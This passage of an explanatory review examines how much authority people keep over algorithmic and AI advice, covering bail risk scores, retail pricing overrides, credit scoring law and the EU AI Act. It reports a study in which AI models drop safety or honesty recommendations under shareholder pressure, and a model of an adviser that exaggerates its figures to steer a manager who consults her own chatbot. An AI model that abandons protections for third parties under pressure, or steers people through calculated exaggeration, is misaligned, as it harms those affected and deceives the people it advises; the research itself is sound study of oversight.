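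When the firm wants that effort, it is more likely to give the person authority. It also invests less in making the AI reliable, and it may adopt a biased one. Slightly worse software could be better for the company if it keeps an analyst paying attention. By the formula above, an analyst who expects the software to decide 90% of budgets regardless of what he finds will put in an effort of only 0.1, and the company will then have nobody who knows enough to notice when the software is wrong.

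This result is theoretical and depends on how much a person's knowledge adds to the AI's. If the analyst rarely knows anything the AI doesn't, the firm gains little by motivating him and should let the AI decide.

### What the maker of the AI controls

If a human adviser's aims differ from the company's, the company can retrain the adviser, change the pay scheme or hire someone else. The company has less control over an AI product, because the vendor's training has already made some kinds of recommendation more likely than others. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) is named after the range of recommendations an AI can realistically produce after that training. The company can change the AI's instructions, and its employees can rephrase their questions, but they can't change the training.

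Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In each, one option matched values that vendors say they train for, such as safety or honesty, and the other served a legitimate business aim. For example, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production to find the source or keep producing while it monitors the problem. Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

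| Model | Dilemmas where it initially favoured the vendor's values | Share of those cases in which pressure reversed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before the vendor's final training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama after that training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The choice of vendor made a large difference on some questions. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's preference in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Pressure never reversed either model's preference on physical safety or honesty.

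Park also had the two versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cost cuts and relocations. Before the final training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The training mostly changed which groups ranked highest, without making the rankings much more balanced.

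The comparison between the two Llamas probably overstates how much flexibility the training removed. The untrained version chose the vendor's option 49% of the time on average, and a model that close to 50% can cross it through noise alone. The final training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer coherently, so the difference doesn't come only from the vendor's values.

Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but tested only short prompts. A company that supplied its own policies, figures and reasons might get different recommendations. The commercial models were also small, and newer or larger models could be more or less flexible.

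Flexibility isn't always desirable, either. Many people would want an AI to keep recommending a halt at the food plant, whatever the boss said about shareholders. An adviser that resists such pressure can protect customers who have no say in the decision. But the company may not know which of its AI's preferences are fixed until it tests them.

These preferences matter most when the manager doesn't investigate. If the AI never proposes closing a loss-making office, she will consider closing it only if she thinks of it herself. In the example with the better adviser, she accepts its proposal in 72% of decisions. The vendor's training helps determine the outcome of those decisions, although the vendor knows nothing about the case. A vendor can also shift recommendations at all its customers with a single update, whereas a human adviser with unusual priorities affects only one company. Park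 therefore advises companies to repeat such tests whenever the model changes.

### A second opinion may not restore control

The finance manager could ask her own chatbot about the software's figure, but the software's designer may expect that. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants to bring a person's final decision close to a target and knows that the person may also consult a personal AI. The adviser can often predict that AI's answer by asking it the same question.

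Suppose the manager's own estimate is 100, her chatbot's is 120, and the adviser wants her to settle on 140. She weights her own estimate and each piece of advice equally. If she never asks the chatbot, the adviser should recommend 180, since she will move halfway to his figure. If she always asks it, the adviser should recommend 200. If there is an even chance that she asks, the best recommendation is about 186, which takes her to 143 if she doesn't ask and 135 if she does. The second opinion makes her harder to steer precisely, but she still ends up near the adviser's target.

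The calculation assumes that she takes 186 at face value. A manager who noticed that the software always exaggerated would discount its advice. The target may be the true value, in which case exaggeration makes her more accurate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment with 69 people, a simple version of the method reduced average forecast errors compared with unadjusted advice. But a vendor could use the same method to steer customers towards a target that suits the vendor.

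### When judges already knew the risk

In all these models, people follow advice because it gives them information they don't have. People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. These reasons are usually hard to separate because most advice does both. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found a case in Kentucky where the information stayed the same and only the recommendation was new.

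After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to pay money to leave jail before trial. Starting in March 2011, the officer calculated a risk score from a fixed checklist. For instance, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

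In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The method of calculating risk did not change.

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions up to June 2013, excluding offences for which police were to stop making arrests under the same law. The rate of release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points more in low-risk and moderate-risk cases than in high-risk cases, which showed no similar rise. That is an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%.

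A second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off, because a score of 13 brought a lenient recommendation and a score of 14 did not. Defendants who scored 14 were also labelled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction, so that comparison alone would mislead. Because both differences existed before the law, Albright subtracted the gap in lenient decisions before the law (6.5 percentage points) from the gap after it (12.7 percentage points). The difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were released without money bail.

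The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been hearing it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges responded the same way whenever they heard the label, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

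After allowing for the other 20%, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points for cases near the high-risk cut-off. This means the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives 50% for cases just below the cut-off, but that figure comes from a September 2024 draft.

The lower end of this range is uncertain because the estimate of 80% is imprecise, with less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same formula would put the lower limit at about zero. A separate check on people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors gives more confidence. Judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk" in these cases, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

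### Was it about blame?

Albright explains the change through the blame that judges expect. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. If the recommendation was to release, the judge can say that the state advised it and expect less blame for the visible mistake. In an interview with McKay, Albright said that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

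A recommendation could change a judge's decisions without changing any prediction, by reducing the downside of a visible mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge rates the downside of setting money bail at 1 and the downside of a released defendant reoffending at 10. The judge will release anyone whose chance of reoffending is below 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the recommendation reduces the downside of reoffending to 7, the limit rises to 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%.

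The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Judges changed their decisions even though they already had the information about risk, so the recommendations did more than inform them about risk. But Albright did not measure how much judges feared blame. Some may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

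Albright offers anecdotes that fit the blame explanation. Judges in New York said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man committed a lethal crime while free on low bail that didn't match his risk assessment. A stronger test would be whether recommendations have more effect on judges who soon face re-election.

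Kentucky's judges kept much of their real authority. Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose from 31% to roughly 46%, so judges still demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where the state recommended otherwise. But whoever set the cut-off gained influence over thousands of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, whereas the state used the same predictions to recommend leniency for all scores below 14.

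An AI vendor makes a similar choice when it turns a predicted chance of default into "approve" or "reject". A lender who never sees the vendor's cutoff may mistake the recommendation for a fact about the borrower.

### An algorithm as a defensible choice

If people follow recommendations partly to protect themselves, they should rely on them more when they expect to answer for the result. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested a version of this in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. In accounting, operating decisions are about what to do, such as whether to sell a building. Reporting decisions are about what to tell outsiders, such as the building's value in the accounts, and outsiders scrutinise them more.

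In one study, 410 people recruited online imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell the house or to report the value on a loan application. They then saw a figure 6% below their own, from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate to within $5,000.

| Purpose and adviser | Weight of advice without accuracy rate | Weight of advice with accuracy rate |
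|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When no accuracy rate was given, people relied on the algorithm considerably more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Someone who first estimated $300,000 would receive advice of $282,000 and settle on about $287,000 for the application and $290,500 for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people see algorithms as objective and therefore good to cite to outsiders. In another experiment with 101 people, 54% preferred the algorithm when their goal was an objective estimate, compared with 37% when their goal was an accurate one.

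The accuracy rate increased the estate agent's influence on the loan application but not the algorithm's. According to Aghazadeh and colleagues, people who expect scrutiny notice that a 90% success rate means a 10% failure rate, and they forgive an algorithm's errors less than a person's. Relying on an algorithm may therefore be a good way to avoid blame only until someone publishes its error rate.

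These results are suggestive at best. No participant had to defend an estimate, and those with the loan application felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The evidence that an accuracy rate affects reliance on the algorithm differently in the two settings is weak (p = 0.06 in a one-tailed test). The participants were not accountants, and an accountant who could lose a licence over a false valuation may respond more strongly or differently.

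Still, accountability doesn't reliably make people check an AI's work more carefully, and it can make them look for a source that others will accept. People can also shift blame to the AI, as some managers did when researchers presented it as an employee.

### When the score counts as the decision

If the person who signs off on a decision and the firm that produced the score behind it can each hold the other responsible, neither may have to explain the decision to the person it affects. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret, and it argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions.

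European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only prepared decisions that others took, but the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

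The Court reasoned that a gap in the law would otherwise leave people unable to get an explanation of their score. The bank would count as the decision-maker but couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it wouldn't have to, because it wouldn't count as having decided anything. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, but then usually requires safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

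The Court looked at something close to real authority, not only at who had the formal right to refuse the loan. But it gave no figure for what counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show it, because a loan officer who studies every application may still agree with an accurate score nearly every time. A court would also need to know what other information the officer had and how long each decision took. A credit agency that wants to stay outside the rule therefore depends on its customers to do more than read the score, although they buy it partly to save that work.

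## Should people be allowed to override the system?

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. It helps when the person has information the system lacks, for example that a department is about to lose half its staff, but it does harm when it brings back error, bias or self-interest that the system would have kept out. Power tends to make people surer of their own estimates, so those with the right to override may do so too often.

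Suppose the finance manager's software drafts 100 budgets and gets 80 of them right. She overrides 20, and each override either corrects a wrong draft or spoils a right one. If she picked the 20 at random, she would correct about 4 and spoil about 16, leaving 68 good budgets. If she knows the departments well and 12 of her 20 overrides fall on wrong drafts, she ends up with 84. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she can improve the results without being a better forecaster than the software overall, as long as more than half of her overrides fall on wrong drafts.

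Overrides are harder to justify when the software is more accurate. When 20% of drafts are wrong, the odds that a given draft is wrong are 1 to 4, so a warning sign justifies an override if it is more than four times as common among wrong drafts as among right ones. When only 5% are wrong, the odds are 1 to 19, and the sign must be more than 19 times as common. A rumour about a department's plans might justify an override at the 20% error rate but not at 5%.

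### Overrides at car-parts retailers

Two field experiments on car parts reached opposite conclusions about whether overrides raise profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

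The loss came from mature and declining products. Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the software learns from past sales and new products have few. A merchant may know that a popular car has just reached the age when a certain part wears out, before the extra demand appears in the sales data.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the newer experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that the software used to plan stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher with their changes than with full automation.

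The results may have differed because the merchants in the newer experiment changed an input and left the final calculation to the software. They could add what they knew about demand without working out how much stock each store should hold. But the two experiments also differed in their software, products and decisions, so they can't show that changing inputs is better than changing outputs.

Kesavan and colleagues also show why knowing something isn't enough. If e is the software's forecast error and c is the merchant's change, the variance of the final error is:

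var(e) + var(c) + 2 × cov(e, c)

The second term is the noise the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Apart from any correction of a constant bias, a merchant improves accuracy only if the third term is negative and larger in size than the second. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance through the second term and removed 4,130 through the third, so the forecasts improved. A merchant who made equally large changes with half as much relevant knowledge would have removed only about 2,065 and made the forecasts worse.

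The fifth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit from merchants' changes to the forecasts, while the changes reduced profit on some of the lower earners. Merchants changed the forecasts of roughly four in five established products, and they could have skipped most of that work with little loss of profit.

Merchants' changes again helped with new products, cutting the average squared forecast error for the growing group from 5.98 to 2.35. They hardly affected the error for established products (2.26 versus 2.25). Only 3% of the products were in the growing group, but the agreement between the two experiments makes this one of the better-supported findings about when overrides help.

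Research on demand forecasts more generally is also mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually improved it. This could be because planners raise forecasts out of optimism but lower them only when they have a good reason.

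### Zalando blocks its managers' prices

Most companies see what happened after an override but not what would have happened without it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) compares the two at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm sets each product's discount in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a deeper one. The prices they set accounted for about 7% of daily price observations and 15% of revenue.

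Managers may spot a trend before it reaches the sales data. But they set one discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm can charge more where demand is stronger.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. Zalando blocked managers' discounts for a random set of product groups. To limit commercial risk, it included only the half of the discounts that its software predicted would perform worst. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked discounts regardless of their predicted performance. The table shows how blocking changed results for the products that managers had tried to reprice.

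| Outcome | Only the discounts expected to do worst | All discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

The 237% profit figure looks enormous partly because the products would have earned so little. With the managers' discounts, one half of that sample would have lost money.

The second experiment showed no overall effect, but this masks two opposite ones. Blocking the half of discounts that the software rated higher reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. The software rated the discounts in advance by comparing the profit margin it predicted at its own price with the margin at the manager's. Zalando could therefore accept the higher-rated overrides and refuse the rest.

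Using the algorithm's ratings to help decide when people may overrule it sounds circular. If the algorithm misses a trend that a manager has spotted, it may also rate that manager too low. The ratings worked on average in the experiments, but a company that used them would still lose some overrides based on knowledge the software lacks.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and the cost of leaving it unsold appears at the end of the season, so the experiments may make blocking overrides look better than it is. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, though random assignment makes it less likely that this affected the results.

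### Old habits at Zara

Some managers override the system because they are still following an old rule. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Zara's software recommended weekly price cuts to maximise revenue, and a 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The manager responsible for prices in each country could override the recommendations.

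In the winter 2010 sales, country managers followed the software's price recommendation 61.0% of the time where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% of the time where franchise partners ran them. When managers departed from the recommendation, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. The software recommended a median price cut of zero, while managers chose a median cut of 19.9%.

Before Zara had the software, managers cut a price if the stock seemed unlikely to run out before the end of the sales, and they apparently kept doing so afterwards. An override was about one percentage point more likely for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. But selling everything doesn't maximise revenue if it means selling most of it too cheaply. The managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, so self-interest doesn't easily explain this behaviour.

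Workload affected the two groups of managers in opposite ways. With each additional price to set within a product group, managers for countries where Zara owns its stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the first group, who worked side by side at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves. The evidence for the effect among franchise managers is weaker, but the effect fits the idea that overloaded people let software decide.

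Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011, it added a revenue score that compared clearance revenue with the value of the stock at regular prices. This had no significant effect. In 2012, it also showed each manager's own score for the same week a year earlier. Adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with that of managers in own-store countries. Managers may not know whether 43 is a good score, but they can see that it is worse than the 51 they had last year.

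Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, since people with unusually high or low figures in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

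The study also measured how often managers followed the software, not whether each override lost money. Revenue scores improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but much else may have changed at Zara in that time.

### Judges who override a risk score

In the shops, a bad override costs the company money, but in a bail court it can jail someone who would have caused no trouble or free someone who goes on to commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

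To judge these overrides, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the court had followed the scores. That is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. But the court assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly all of them. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

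They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge therefore counts as worse than the algorithm only for releasing the wrong people, not for being stricter. This also removes from the comparison much of the effect of the fear of blame that Albright suspected among Kentucky's judges, since that fear should mainly affect how many people a judge releases.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

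The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested. If the rate would have been 14.7% had all defendants been released, it would have been only about 9% among those the judges detained ((14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17). So the judges seem to have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. The 9% is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

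The 69% figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The 90% figure is more certain. It barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just focusing on the most serious crimes. Judges could still have had aims the law didn't allow, such as keeping a parent at home. If a judge overrode the system for that reason and the parent missed court, the override would count here as a mistake.

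### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so overrides can help even in a court where most do harm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so their success was not just luck.

The better judges did not override the system less often than the others. They were no more experienced, and they did not differ in gender, race or politics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and police work was the only background that predicted performance.

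The weaker and better judges treated the information in the risk score almost identically, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants with warning signs that did predict trouble, such as a charge of violence against an adult. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

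The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case in front of them. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges' success came from requiring it and not from choosing well whom to release, which complicates the comparison with the algorithm. The researchers also counted judges as better unless they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, so some judges in the better group probably were worse.

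Across the studies of merchants, category managers and judges, useful overrides drew on a relevant fact missing from the software's data, such as a product's prospects or a defendant's addiction. Poor overrides often came from a rule or impression that the person would have applied in any case. An employer could ask people to name the missing fact before they override, then check whether overrides with such a reason turn out better, though none of these studies tested that.

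### Would the results be the same with current AI?

None of these systems was a language model. Zara's software dates from 2008, and the court's risk score was a simple checklist. Angelova and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025, but their data end in March 2020. The newer car-parts experiment also tested conventional forecasting software.

Research from 2026 is still largely about systems of this kind. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several in which judges often overrode such recommendations. It treats the finding about the better judges as suggestive because there were only 62 judges. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites evidence that people who monitor an algorithm are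 less likely to intervene when its recommendations are least accurate. If that holds for current AI, people will tend to miss the cases where an override would help most.

No published field experiment appears to have compared letting people override a language model with preventing them from doing so. As software improves, fewer people's overrides should help, and the bail study offers some evidence for this. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's checklist with a more accurate machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

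Language models may also reduce the advantage people had over algorithms. Zalando's managers knew about trends that were hard to turn into data for a pricing algorithm, but a language model can read fashion magazines and customer reviews. A court's model could read the notes on a defendant's mental health. People would then have an advantage only when they know something nobody has written down, such as what a head of department said to the finance manager over lunch.

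Unlike a checklist, however, a language model may misread a document or invent a figure. A person who checks the original can catch these mistakes without being good at forecasting. For such mistakes, the right to override could be more useful than the older experiments suggest, provided people have time to check.

### When the right exists only on paper

All of these studies judged overrides by how well they served the system's purpose, such as profit or fewer missed court dates. People may also need to override a system because its purpose conflicts with the interests of someone it affects. A rule that lets them do so does little good if their employer penalises them for using it.

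The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

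For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only by moving another out sooner. Staff could still argue for exceptions in individual cases, but they would lose their jobs if they did so often.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The company says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit that followed has no merit.

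The suit began in federal court in Minnesota the same month. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that it could involve thousands of people in 21 states. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. These depend largely on the insurer's own documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court may have to consider who actually made them.

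The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, wrote in a September 2026 article, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Records of how often staff departed from the predictions, and what happened to those who did, would be better evidence than either side's description of the policy.

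Many reports of the case repeat the claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and puts the share of patients who appeal at only about 0.2%. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 patients were wrongly refused care, but their reversals are weak evidence about the 9,980 who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low number of appeals is also a problem, because if staff can't depart from the prediction and patients don't contest it, hardly anyone is left to correct it.

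### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that people can override high-risk AI systems in practice. The systems it classes as high-risk include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and managing workers. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

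Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that told staff to stay within 1% of a prediction would have trouble showing that those staff had the authority to depart from it. But the Act doesn't mention performance targets or set a minimum number of overrides, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much pressure employers can put on staff to follow a prediction.

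The Act also can't ensure that people override well. Many of the 62 bail judges had legal training or long experience, and all had full authority to ignore the risk score, but most of them still did worse by overriding it than they would have by following it. Competence in the Act's sense would have to include knowing when one's own judgement improves a decision. An employer could find out when it does by recording the outcome of every override, and could show people their own results, much as Zara showed its managers last year's score. The employer would also have to leave some decisions to the system at random, as Zalando did, to learn what would have happened without an override.

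These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a company can name an employee as the overseer of its recruitment software without having to show under the Act that she has the training to question a ranking or the authority to change it.
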